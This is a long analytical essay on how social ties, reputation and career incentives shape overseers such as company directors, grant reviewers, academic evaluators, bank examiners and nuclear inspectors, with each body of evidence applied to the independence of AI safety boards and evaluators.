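The result for first terms bears most directly on dependence. Independent directors in China can serve two three-year terms at a company, so a director needs management's goodwill to get a second term but can't serve a third. The gap between the terms remained when Jiang and colleagues controlled for experience in the industry, which is some evidence against the explanation that second-term directors know the company better. The effect is modest, at five points, or about a seventh of the average.

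Jiang and colleagues also found less dissent among directors who shared a birthplace, employer, university cohort or military unit with the company's chairman, chief executive or ultimate owner. Chairmen and chief executives of other companies were the least likely of any profession to dissent, and lawyers the most. Lawyers may care more about opinion outside the boardroom, but they also know more about the legal trouble a bad proposal can bring.

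Directors who dissented left the board before the end of their term in 10.7% of cases, against 7.1% for other directors, and their companies reappointed 45% of them, against 56% of the others. But over the next three years, they gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board who hadn't dissented. Roughly, the 11-point drop in the chance of keeping one seat nearly cancels that gain.

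Jiang and colleagues conclude that career concerns make directors more willing to confront management. Younger directors dissent more, which supports this. But the extra board seats went mainly to dissenters who had been little known, while well-known directors dissented most. Well-known dissenters also faced no detectable increase in the risk of losing their current seat, so they may have spoken up because they were secure rather than because they hoped for promotion.

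Another study of China casts doubt on whether directors are rewarded for dissent. In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) examined directors who publicly objected to major board decisions. Share prices fell at the company concerned but rose at other companies linked to it through its directors, which suggests that investors valued directors who objected. Yet these directors tended to lose more directorships and were not rewarded in the long run. One explanation Du and colleagues offer is that some Chinese companies prefer lax directors. The two studies measure dissent differently, and together they leave it unclear whether a Chinese director who objects should expect to gain or lose seats.

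Some directors may dissent because they fear punishment rather than because they want other directors' respect. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that independent directors in China voted against management more often after regulators penalised another director in their network for negligence. The effect was long lasting, and stronger when the two directors had personal characteristics in common. When regulators penalised a company, its independent directors faced a 44% chance of a personal penalty on average, and having dissented on the related proposal reduced that to about 31%.

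Comparing votes on the same proposal also leaves out proposals that never reach a vote. In comparisons across companies, rather than within a single board, first-term directors did not dissent less. Jiang and colleagues think this is because managers avoid bringing dubious proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them. If so, a strong board may have little visible conflict, and counting dissenting votes would make it look weak.

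### Directors who missed a fraud

If reputation instead works as a bond, overseers should lose some of it when they fail. Fich and Shivdasani, in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, tested this prediction by following outside directors after shareholders sued their companies for financial fraud.

The sued companies didn't drop these directors unusually often, but the directors lost a significant number of their seats at other companies. They lost more when the alleged fraud was severe or when monitoring for fraud had been more clearly their responsibility. So the bond seems real in this market, even though the companies with the most direct experience of the failure didn't enforce it.

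Directors were more likely to lose seats at companies with stronger corporate governance, and those companies rose in value when the directors left. A director who sat only on weakly governed boards might therefore have faced little penalty.

Fraud suits also make failures unusually visible, since they name a company, a period and a specific deception. The earlier study of fraud detection found that people who exposed fraud often gained little. Together with Fich and Shivdasani's results, this suggests that directors have reason to avoid being exposed for a failure, but less reason to look for problems.

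### How the same ambition can produce strong or weak boards

In Levit and Malenko's model, directors can win more seats by pleasing either shareholders or managers, so a good reputation can mean different things. That could explain why some of these findings seem to conflict.

The model has two companies with *K* directors each. At each company, the directors vote on a measure that would shift control from managers to shareholders, such as making it easier for shareholders to nominate directors. *Δ* is how much a director prefers shareholder control to management control. It varies by director and is negative if she prefers management control. People outside the company see which side ends up in control, but not how anyone voted.

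Each company then has a probability *δ* of needing a new director, and whoever controls it makes the choice. Shareholders look for someone friendly to shareholders, and managers look for someone friendly to managers. A second seat is worth *α* to a director, and her chance of being the one chosen from her board is 1/*K*. Let *τ* be the probability that shareholders control the other company. A shareholder-friendly reputation is then worth *αδτ*/*K* to her, and a management-friendly one is worth *αδ*(1 − *τ*)/*K*. When her vote could decide the outcome, she votes for the measure if

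*Δ* > (*αδ*/*K*)(1 − 2*τ*)

If shareholders probably control the other company, *τ* is above one half and the right side is negative, so even a director who slightly prefers the managers votes to curb them. If managers probably control it, even a director who mildly favours shareholders votes against curbing the managers. Directors at the other company make the same calculation about her board, so each board's choice gives the other more reason to make the same choice.

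One of Levit and Malenko's numerical examples shows how large this effect can be. Each board has nine directors, the measure needs five votes to pass, and each company has a 20% chance of needing a new director. The percentages below follow from their results.

| Value of another seat (*α*) | What directors expect of the other board | Each director's chance of voting to curb managers | Chance that shareholders gain control |
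|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | 46% | 40% |
| 5 | Managers will probably keep control | 44% | 35% |
| 50 | Managers will keep control | 5% | Almost zero |
| 50 | Shareholders will gain control | 98% | Almost certain |

Directors who care little about another seat mostly vote according to their own views, but nearly all of those who care a great deal do what they think other boards want. The last two rows describe the same directors with the same ambition, and both outcomes sustain themselves. A third outcome is possible at *α* = 50, with votes split almost evenly, but it is unstable because a small change in what directors expect would push both boards towards one extreme.

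Several of the findings above fit this model. The directors Westphal and Khanna studied seem to have worked where other boards disliked change, while Fich and Shivdasani found that well-governed companies were more likely to punish failure. The differences Lel and Miller found between countries also fit. These findings don't directly show that a country could switch from one outcome to the other, because countries with weak boards also tend to have different laws and courts.

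But norms among directors can change. In *Defections from the Inner Circle*, Westphal and Zajac examined ten years of data on large US companies and argued that chief executives who sit on other companies' boards usually protect their fellow chief executives, but may push for tighter control once their own board has imposed it on them. If that is right, reform at one company could spread to others through chief executives who would normally resist it.

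Ambition can help in the right conditions. In *Independent Director Reputation Incentives*, Masulis and Mobbs studied directors who held several board seats of varying prestige. Companies did better for their shareholders when more of their independent directors considered the company's board one of their more prestigious seats. Directors seem to put more effort into the boards that matter most to their reputation.

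The model also implies that greater transparency about what happens in the boardroom should strengthen monitoring where governance is already strong and weaken it further where managers are in charge, because it helps directors advertise whichever reputation is rewarded. Where toughness is rewarded, directors can also be too tough. A director may vote to restrain managers who know better than she does, just to look independent. If every director does this, shareholders can no longer tell which ones are really on their side.

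### Friends, appointees and the Oracle case

A director can also go easy on a chief executive because she likes him, even if she doesn't want another board seat. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, compared the usual definition of an independent board with a stricter one that also excluded social ties, such as having attended the same university. In their data, 87% of boards were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% by the stricter one.

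Boards that met both definitions paid chief executives significantly less than boards that met only the usual one. They also tied pay and dismissal more closely to performance. This could be because directors are lenient with friends, but a powerful chief executive might also get both a friendly board and high pay. The Chinese votes weaken that objection, since directors with social ties dissented less than untied colleagues considering the same proposal.

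Directors' ties to the chief executive can matter even without an old friendship. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), measured the share of each board's members who had joined after the current chief executive took office. As that share rose, the chief executive's pay rose without a matching increase in how closely it followed performance, and he became less likely to lose his job over poor results. Counting only the independent directors who had joined before the chief executive predicted good monitoring better than counting all the independent directors.

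Gratitude is one possible explanation, and selection is another, because chief executives influence new appointments and may favour people who already agree with them. A chief executive who has lasted for years, perhaps because he is good at the job, will also have more of his own appointees on the board. Coles and colleagues tried to allow for length of service, but ruling out every version of this explanation is hard.

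A Delaware court had to decide how much such ties should count in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Shareholders of the software company Oracle alleged that its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors had sold shares knowing the company would miss its forecasts. Oracle's board asked two newer directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate and decide whether the lawsuit should go ahead, and they recommended ending it.

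One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor, and had taught one of the two investigators years before. Another was a major donor to Stanford, and Ellison had given it money and discussed giving much more. Both investigators had tenure, so nobody could easily have punished them for a hostile report. The judge, Leo Strine, still ruled that the committee had not proved its independence, and he let the case continue. He wrote that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," meaning that people also act out of friendship and loyalty to colleagues.

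The ruling is good evidence that a careful observer can doubt the independence of people with secure jobs and no money at stake, but it isn't evidence that the committee was lenient. Strine didn't find that the professors had acted in bad faith, and in 2004 he ended the insider-trading claims against Ellison and Oracle's finance chief without a trial because the evidence was too weak. The committee may have been right, but its report could not settle the matter because of its ties to the accused.

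The outcome also depended on who had the burden of proof. A committee that wants to end a shareholder lawsuit must show that it is independent, whereas courts normally presume that directors are. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, Delaware's Supreme Court held that ordinary friendship and moving in the same social circles were not enough to overcome that presumption. A court could therefore find that a friendship disqualified a director in one proceeding but not in another.

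### When the board's task is safety

The studies of social ties probably carry over best to a safety board. A director who likes the chief executive, or owes him her seat, may find it hard to oppose him whether the issue is his pay or the release of a dangerous model. The size of the effect could be quite different, since the risk from a new model is much harder to compare across companies than pay is.

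The rewards for toughness carry over much less well to AI companies. Tough directors in these studies were mostly protecting shareholders' money, and shareholders had ways to reward them. At an AI company, shareholders may want a release that a safety board ought to stop. A director could then please both audiences in Levit and Malenko's model, shareholders and managers, by letting the release go ahead.

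A reputation for delaying unsafe releases would help a director win another seat only if other boards wanted such directors. Few companies have a safety board, though OpenAI and Anthropic have governing bodies with a safety role. Ordinary company boards offer many more seats, but most have no obvious reason to value someone who once held up a profitable product. In the model's terms, *τ* would be low, and the directors who most wanted another seat would be the least willing to object.

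Failures of safety oversight may also be harder to trace to a director than fraud, since a risky release that happens to go well looks like good judgement. A disaster might reveal the mistake, but a director's concern for their reputation is a weak safeguard if that reputation suffers only after a disaster.

Public dissent might still help. Dissenting directors in China rarely blocked a proposal, but the company's share price typically fell by 2 to 2.6% around the announcement, banks lent it less afterwards, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. A safety director who lost a vote could set off similar consequences if the company had to publish her reasons and a regulator had to look into them. If she had to keep her objection confidential, only the colleagues she had opposed would know about it.

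The small number of safety boards could even be an advantage. In an economy with thousands of boards, one company's preferences hardly change how a director's reputation affects her chances of getting other seats. But two or three leading AI companies might make up most of the market for safety directors. If they started recruiting people who had opposed a release elsewhere, a director considering an objection would have much less reason to expect it to end her career on boards.

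## What peer review shows about judging one's own field

Peer review is a better place than company boards to measure what closeness adds. A director who went to university with the chief executive may know no more about the company than a stranger does, whereas journals, funding agencies and universities ask scientists to judge other scientists' work because they know the field. Everyone involved also belongs to one professional community. Researchers can count citations years later, which gives a rough check on whether the work deserved a favourable verdict.

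### Better information against bias

Panels of working scientists decide most grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Li (2017) studied how these reviewers treat proposals close to their own research in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. She found that they were better informed about such proposals but also more biased, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate the costs of bias."

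In her model, a reviewer who works in the applicant's area gets a clearer signal of the proposal's quality, but also gains a private benefit, *B*, if NIH funds it. The panel wants to fund proposals whose expected quality is above *U*, the value of the best alternative use of the money. The reviewer recommends every proposal above *U* − *B*, so those between *U* − *B* and *U* get through when they shouldn't. If *B* is too large, the panel does better to ignore the reviewer.

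Suppose, with invented numbers, that *U* is 60 and a specialist's estimates of quality are spread evenly from 0 to 100. An outsider can't tell proposals apart as well, so her estimates are spread evenly from 25 to 75.

| Reviewer | *B* | Average gain per proposal over the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 2.25 |
| Specialist | 0 | 8 |
| Specialist | 10 | 7.5 |
| Specialist | 20 | 6 |
| Specialist | 30 | 3.5 |
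| Specialist | 40 | 0 |

The specialist is the better judge until *B* reaches about 34. A small bias does little damage because the proposals it lets through are nearly good enough, but doubling the bias quadruples the damage. In AI, a bias that feels small to the overseer may have a large effect. If bias leads her to report a 1% chance of catastrophe instead of 3%, her estimate moves by only two percentage points, but her report leaves out two-thirds of the expected harm.

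*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft of the same paper, uses 93,558 grant applications from 1992 to 2005 to measure the two effects. Li counts it as bias when panels favour applicants in their members' areas regardless of the proposal's quality, and as information when quality predicts funding better for those applicants than for others.

Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To measure the quality of rejected proposals, Li counted later citations to papers the applicant published on the same topic within about a year of the review. This was possible because scientists usually apply for these grants with nearly finished research.

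Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would not have separated the effect of closeness from that of merit. Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. An average panel had 17 permanent and 13 temporary members. Their qualifications were similar, but permanent members had more influence because they wrote far more of the initial assessments.

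Each related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, which helped the applicant as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would have. But panels also judged related applicants more accurately. An extra 100 future citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants with a related permanent member, against 0.67 points for the others. Li estimates that if panels had treated related applicants like everyone else, the research that NIH funded would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications.

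The net benefit was small, and other differences between panels mattered more. In the worst quarter to third of panels, better proposals were less likely to get funding.

NIH also bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the proposal. Li therefore measured the effect of shared research interests after NIH had excluded many of the reviewers with the closest personal ties to applicants. Her result supports hiring an evaluator who has worked on the same technical problem as a company's safety team, but it has little bearing on whether to hire one who is friends with the team.

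Li's use of citations as a yardstick also has a weakness, because they come from the same community as the reviewers. If a whole field overrates one approach, a reviewer who shares its enthusiasm will look perceptive. Li's comparison of equally well-known applicants reduces this problem within a field, but can't reveal an error that the entire field makes. She also worries about discouraging newcomers, a loss that citation counts would not measure. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she said that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might look at a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it.

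Reviewers don't always favour their own area. In a grant experiment by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They may have noticed more flaws in work they understood well, or been harder on rivals.

### Advisers and acquaintances on Spanish committees

Spain's system for promoting academics shows what can happen when close personal ties remain. From 2002 to 2006, candidates for professorships had to pass a national examination before a committee of seven, drawn by lot from all eligible professors in the discipline. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012) used this lottery to compare candidates who had the same chance of getting a friendly evaluator, only some of whom got one. Their data cover 967 examinations and more than 31,000 applications, of which about 11% succeeded.

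| Candidate's tie to a committee member | Increase in the chance of promotion | Research record of those promoted, compared with others promoted |
|---|---|---|
| PhD adviser or co-author | 78% | Weaker before and after |
| Colleague from the same university | 35% | Weaker before and after |
| Weak tie, such as having sat on the candidate's thesis committee | 19% | Stronger afterwards, though only marginally significant |
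| Indirect tie, such as a shared co-author | None detected | Not applicable |

Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate about as much as being one standard deviation better on publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees all at once. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that merits these measures miss could explain so large an advantage, though strongly connected candidates might, for example, have been good teachers or generous colleagues.

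Spanish law required evaluators to withdraw in cases of well-known friendship. The lottery assigned 832 professors to judge their own former PhD students, and 22 of them resigned. Recusal rules seem to achieve almost nothing when only the person with the conflict enforces them. Evaluators with strong research records favoured their contacts about as much as the others did.

Strong ties were also 56% more common in small disciplines, and each one raised a candidate's chances more than in larger ones. This is worrying for AI evaluation, which is a small field.

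Zinovyeva and Bagues suggest that the best evaluator may be close enough to a candidate to know the work but not so close as to owe the candidate anything. This could reconcile their results with Li's, because NIH's conflict rules excluded most of the relationships that biased evaluations in Spain but kept the reviewers who understood the research.

*Promotion through Connections* (Bramoullé and Huremović, 2017) complicates this account with a way to distinguish favouritism from private information without waiting to see how candidates turn out. Favouritism lowers the standard for connected candidates. Private information makes a committee's decisions about them look more random to an outsider, because it leads the committee to reject some who look good on paper and promote others who don't.

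They applied this method to the Spanish data, to academic promotions in Italy and to political promotions in China. They found favouritism towards every type of candidate, but evaluators had better information only about academics seeking associate professorships. Candidates for full professorships had long public records, so a committee member who knew them personally had less to add. By the same reasoning, an insider's knowledge should be most valuable when a kind of AI system is new, and less valuable as outsiders publish more about it.

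Journal editors seem to use their contacts better than Spanish committees did. *Social Ties in Academia* (2015) found that former students and colleagues of editors at top economics journals published more during those editors' terms. But in earlier research that Bramoullé and Huremović cite, articles by authors connected to the editor tended to receive more citations, a sign that editors were finding good papers rather than doing favours. One plausible reason for the difference is that an editor who publishes friends' weak papers damages her own journal, whereas a Spanish evaluator could promote a weak candidate and leave a university to bear the consequences. An AI evaluator who misses a danger may be more like the Spanish evaluator, unless someone later traces the harm to her report.

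### What outsiders do when a star dies

People can also defer to leading figures they have no ties to. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked against similar subfields whose eminent scientists survived.

After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. This increase was largest among the most-cited 1% of papers, at about 38%, and there was no detectable increase among papers with below-average citations. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew mainly on research from outside it.

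The stars probably hadn't used their power to keep rivals out, since only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and only three edited journals in the five years before they died. The effect was also concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a star was enough to put outsiders off.

If so, deference can keep good work out of a field even when nobody threatens anyone. It isn't clear, though, that the outsiders feared disapproval. A brilliant scientist who is still publishing leaves fewer discoveries for others, and outsiders may have expected to be beaten to them. Most of the new papers also didn't overturn the subfield's accepted views, so the study is better evidence of reluctance to compete with a star scientist than of reluctance to criticise one.

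Formal power did seem to matter after the star's death. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators held positions that influenced funding or publication. Suggestive evidence also pointed to less entry where researchers often worked together. These are correlations, and such subfields may differ in other ways.

### Signing a critical review

Fear of reprisal is easier to test directly, by varying whether the people under review can find out who criticised them. Van Rooyen and colleagues did this at the medical journal *BMJ* in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999). They sent each manuscript to two reviewers and randomly assigned one to have their name revealed to the authors.

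Reviewers who expected authors to learn their names didn't become noticeably kinder. Revealing names made no significant difference to the quality of the reviews, the time they took or whether they recommended publication. But 35% of those asked to be identified declined to review, against 23% of those who could stay anonymous, so naming reviewers loses about one in six of those who would have reviewed anonymously. These may be the reviewers most afraid of reprisal, in which case the trial could not measure how much they would have softened their reviews.

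In *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, Bravo and colleagues (2019) studied a milder change, in which the journals published the reports but let reviewers choose whether to sign them. Across 18,525 reviews, publication had no significant effect on reviewers' willingness to take part, their recommendations or their speed. Only 8.1% agreed to reveal their names.

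Reviewers evidently don't mind strangers reading their criticism, but most prefer that nobody can connect it to them. Some of this preference may come from habit or fear of being wrong in public, rather than fear of making enemies. An embedded AI evaluator can't be anonymous, because the staff whose work she criticises have met her. The *BMJ* trial gives some hope that she will write what she thinks once she has accepted the job. It also suggests that some capable people will avoid the job, and readers of her report won't know who they were.

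### Central bankers on their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought large quantities of bonds to stimulate their economies, a policy called quantitative easing. Researchers inside and outside those banks then estimated how well it had worked. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared 54 of these studies in *Fifty Shades of QE*.

Central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did, and described their findings in more positive language. Those who reported larger effects on output later had better careers at their banks.

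We would expect that link between findings and promotion if the banks rewarded welcome results, but it doesn't show that anyone adjusted an estimate to get ahead. Central bankers may know more about the policy than academics do, and people who believe in it may be more likely to join a central bank and rise there. But a larger estimate isn't in itself a sign of a better economist, so ability alone is a weak explanation for the promotions.

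The study can't isolate the effect of esteem, because a central bank pays its researchers as well as judging them. Fabo and colleagues also surveyed central banks and found that management was substantially involved in producing research. These economists were assessing their own employer's policy, so they were more like company staff writing a risk report than outside evaluators. Economists with corporate board seats, who viewed executive pay more favorably in Zingales's data, are more like someone who has a separate job but has friends and prospects in the industry.

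### Where the comparison with AI oversight fails

Peer reviewers are usually anonymous, unpaid and numerous. An NIH applicant may know who sits on her panel, but the members vote in secret and NIH averages about 30 scores, so she can't tell who gave her a low one. An AI company can often work out which evaluator wrote a damaging paragraph. Journals usually pay their reviewers nothing, and no applicant can offer a reviewer several times her salary, as an AI company might offer an evaluator. Li's data contain 18,916 reviewers, so NIH can exclude an applicant's friends and still find specialists. An AI regulator that excluded a company's friends might have very few specialists left.

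AI companies also have more power over their evaluators than grant applicants have over their reviewers. A reviewer can harm an applicant's career, but the applicant can usually do little in return unless she later reviews the reviewer's work. An AI company could hire its evaluator, work with her or exclude her.

Finally, NIH panels rank proposals against one another for a limited budget. If every reviewer became more generous to every applicant, the same proposals would win. An AI evaluator can pass any number of models, so general leniency can let them all through.

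These differences suggest that dependence probably does more harm in AI oversight than in peer review. Inside knowledge could also be more valuable, since applicants put their case in writing for a panel, while much of what matters about an AI system is known only inside the company. Li's net benefit of 2–3% is so small that a moderate change in either the harm or the value could erase it, so it doesn't show whether insiders are better overseers of AI.

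| Study | View it supports |
|---|---|
| Li | Insiders are better overseers, by a small margin and with the closest personal ties excluded |
| Zinovyeva and Bagues | Dependence weakens oversight for strong ties; insiders are better for weak ones |
| Bramoullé and Huremović | Dependence weakens oversight throughout; insiders also know more about junior candidates |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Dependence weakens oversight, but only indirectly, since staying out of a field isn't the same as softening a criticism |
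| Van Rooyen and colleagues | Neither dependence nor its absence clearly; named reviewers were no softer, but more people declined |
| Bravo and colleagues | The same, with stronger evidence that reviewers want to stay anonymous |
| Fabo and colleagues | Money and an employer's power matter, though concern for esteem could contribute |

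## Does esteem matter when no job is at stake?

Inspectors who work inside a bank, a nursing home or a nuclear plant see the people they inspect far more often than a journal reviewer sees an author. They have reason to want those people's good opinion even if they would never work for them. If esteem matters in itself, we would expect inspectors to be more lenient with people they identify with or meet every day, regardless of their own career plans. No real workplace completely removes the prospect of a job, so in each case we have to ask how much of the leniency that prospect could explain.

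### Supervisors who say "we"

About half of the people who supervise banks and other financial firms in the Netherlands used to work in the industry. For *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed supervisors at the Dutch central bank, where both researchers worked, and at the authority that polices conduct in financial markets. They analysed answers from 254 people.

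Supervisors rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with six statements measuring how strongly they identified with the financial sector. One was that criticism of the sector "feels like a personal insult," and another was that they usually say "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. The average score was 3.2, below the midpoint. Supervisors identified more strongly with their own agency (4.8) and their profession (4.5).

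Those who had spent longer in the industry identified with it slightly more. An extra 6.4 years (one standard deviation) was associated with identification that was 0.18 standard deviations higher. Performance, in turn, was 0.17 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of identification.

Multiplying these two links gives the effect of past employment on performance through identification. For 6.4 years in the industry, the effect is about 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. Even if both links are causal, that is too small to matter much for the average supervisor.

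The effect depended on how strongly supervisors identified with their profession. Among those who identified weakly (one standard deviation below average), the regression implies that performance was about 0.37 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of identification with the sector, compared with 0.03 among those who identified strongly. A supervisor can apparently feel close to bankers without doing a worse job if she also identifies strongly with her profession.

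Respondents answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether identification or performance came first. A supervisor who feels that her boss undervalues her might start to feel closer to her old colleagues at the banks. Veltrop and de Haan argue that identification is the cause, since past employment must have come before current performance. But this works only if past employment has no other effect on performance, and former bankers also bring knowledge and habits from their old jobs.

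Identification and performance are also almost uncorrelated in the raw data (−0.05). The link appears only after controlling for how strongly supervisors identify with their profession and agency. Controlling for this could be right, since some people identify with every group they belong to, but it makes the result depend on the statistical model.

The biggest problem is how the survey measured performance. Because supervisors answered anonymously, Veltrop and de Haan couldn't look up their records, so they asked each supervisor how her boss would rate her on items such as whether she completes her assigned duties. These ratings don't measure toughness, since at an agency that disliked confrontation, a lenient supervisor might expect a better rating than a tough one.

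In Veltrop and de Haan's regression, supervisors who had served longer at the agency identified slightly more with the sector, and the difference was statistically significant. This seems to contradict their conclusion that identification doesn't change with years of service. Years of contact with banks may gradually change how supervisors see themselves, but supervisors who like the sector may also stay longer.

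### From attitudes to enforcement

An inspector who sympathises with an industry may still enforce the rules. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) tested this by comparing Australian nursing home inspectors' attitudes with how tough their enforcement was.

They found that capture involved three separate attitudes, and an inspector could have one without the others. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and some weren't tough on enforcement. Former senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes, while identification and sympathy were related to wanting an industry job in the future.

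That makes it harder to separate esteem from career hopes. An inspector who hopes to run a nursing home may come to see things as its managers do, but an inspector who already admires the managers may also want to join them. The Dutch survey didn't cover whether supervisors hoped to return to the industry, so career hopes may account for some of the identification it measured.

The inspectors' attitudes and industry ties explained little of how tough their enforcement was. This is the best evidence against a large effect of esteem, because it concerns what inspectors did rather than what they felt. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends on an inspector's situation, and that banning moves between industry and regulator is a flawed remedy.

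The result may not carry over to AI. A nursing home inspector can see whether residents are clean and fed, and the earlier model of an overseer's decision predicts that dependence has little effect when the evidence is that clear. The evidence on whether an AI model might sabotage its developer is less clear, so sympathy could affect an evaluator's conclusion more.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. This could weaken oversight even if no inspector softened. If an agency recruits equal numbers of tough and soft inspectors, loses 20% of its tough ones and 10% of its soft ones each year, and replaces everyone who leaves, its staff will eventually be only one-third tough. A study that followed individual inspectors would show no change in any of them.

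### Bank examiners at Goldman Sachs

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to find out why the bank's examiners had failed to act on the growing risks. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, he interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that his findings would stay secret.

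Beim's 2009 report said that some people believed supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been less aggressive in finding and following up on problems. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked him to remove the remark, and he refused. The commission investigating the financial crisis released the report in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

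Three weeks is very little time to make close friends at a bank or line up a job there, so new examiners may instead have learned deference from their colleagues. Beim thought some of the deference came from a natural wish to get on with people one sees every day. But much of his report was about relationships inside the New York Fed, where examiners feared contradicting their bosses and managers' search for consensus weakened findings. An overseer who criticises a company can therefore lose esteem even if nobody at the company minds, because her own colleagues may think she is being difficult.

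The New York Fed responded by hiring more specialists and placing them inside the largest banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in bank compliance, who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, so outsiders can hear examiners deciding how hard to press the bank.

In one case, Goldman had agreed to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years, which made Santander's finances look stronger. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, privately called the deal "legal but shady." Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's approval, but the team dropped the point when a Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit. Afterwards, one examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals.

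By law, banks must give the New York Fed any information it asks for. But Goldman had volunteered the news of this deal, and examiners can't ask about a deal they have never heard of. So an overseer with a legal right to information still needs the company's goodwill.

Segarra's main task was to check whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance, and she concluded that it didn't. In *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*, ProPublica reported that specialist examiners from other large banks had heard her evidence and agreed, according to Segarra and another examiner who was present.

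Silva wanted a softer conclusion. In a recorded meeting, he asked why they couldn't say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" that needed dramatic improvement. Segarra said her superiors could overrule her after she submitted her finding, but she wouldn't change it herself. A week later, Silva fired her, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to "substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's."

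In a public statement, the New York Fed (2014) said that the facts didn't support Segarra's allegations, that it had dismissed her entirely because of her performance, and that she had never worked as an examiner before. It also said it had reformed its supervision after Beim's report. Silva had pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct, and a committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve system agreed with him that Goldman had a policy. Segarra said that nobody on the committee had spoken to her. Some of her colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, though one told ProPublica that she was "a breath of fresh air."

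Segarra sued under a law that protects bank regulators' employees from retaliation for reporting possible violations of a law or regulation. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014 because she had not adequately alleged such retaliation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015). There was no trial on whether she was right about Goldman or why she lost her job.

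The hope of a job at Goldman doesn't explain the dispute well, because Segarra, the examiner who was hardest on the bank, had repeatedly sought a job there. Goldman said she had interviewed unsuccessfully three times, and she remembered four.

Silva's explanation of his own position had more to do with esteem, but that of colleagues at the New York Fed, not Goldman's. He had called the Santander deal fraudulent, the Fed's lawyers had thought that absurd, and as a result, he said, "I didn't get taken seriously." He expected the same to happen if his team claimed that Goldman had no policy at all. He may have judged sensibly which criticism would survive review, or his concern may have weakened a finding that several specialists had accepted. It isn't possible to tell which from the recordings.

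### Nuclear regulators in Japan and the United States

At the New York Fed, the disagreement at least came up in a meeting. Japan's nuclear regulators shared so many of the industry's assumptions that they had no real dispute with it over some of the most important safety questions.

In 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the 2011 Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but the regulators didn't make TEPCO fix the problem. Earlier, a government safety body had told operators that they needn't plan for a long loss of all power because it was so unlikely, and then asked the operators to write the justification for that decision.

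Regulators and operators were both committed to the idea that Japanese nuclear plants were safe. A new rule would have implied that the existing plants were not safe enough, and so embarrassed the regulators as well as the industry. A regulator who has staked her reputation on the same claim as a company can be lenient for this reason even if she likes no one who works there.

The Fukushima case can't show the effect of esteem alone, though, because the main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Japanese officials often took jobs in industries they had overseen. The commission also blamed the regulators' lack of expertise, which made them rely on the companies. More distance from the industry would not have solved that problem and might have made it worse.

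The United States puts nuclear inspectors physically closer to the industry but tries to keep them separate in other ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, where they work every day. The NRC employs them and normally moves them after at most seven years at one site. The limit is a precaution against the risk that inspectors grow too familiar with a plant over time, even though the plant doesn't pay them and can't dismiss them. It isn't evidence that inspectors who stay longer become lenient.

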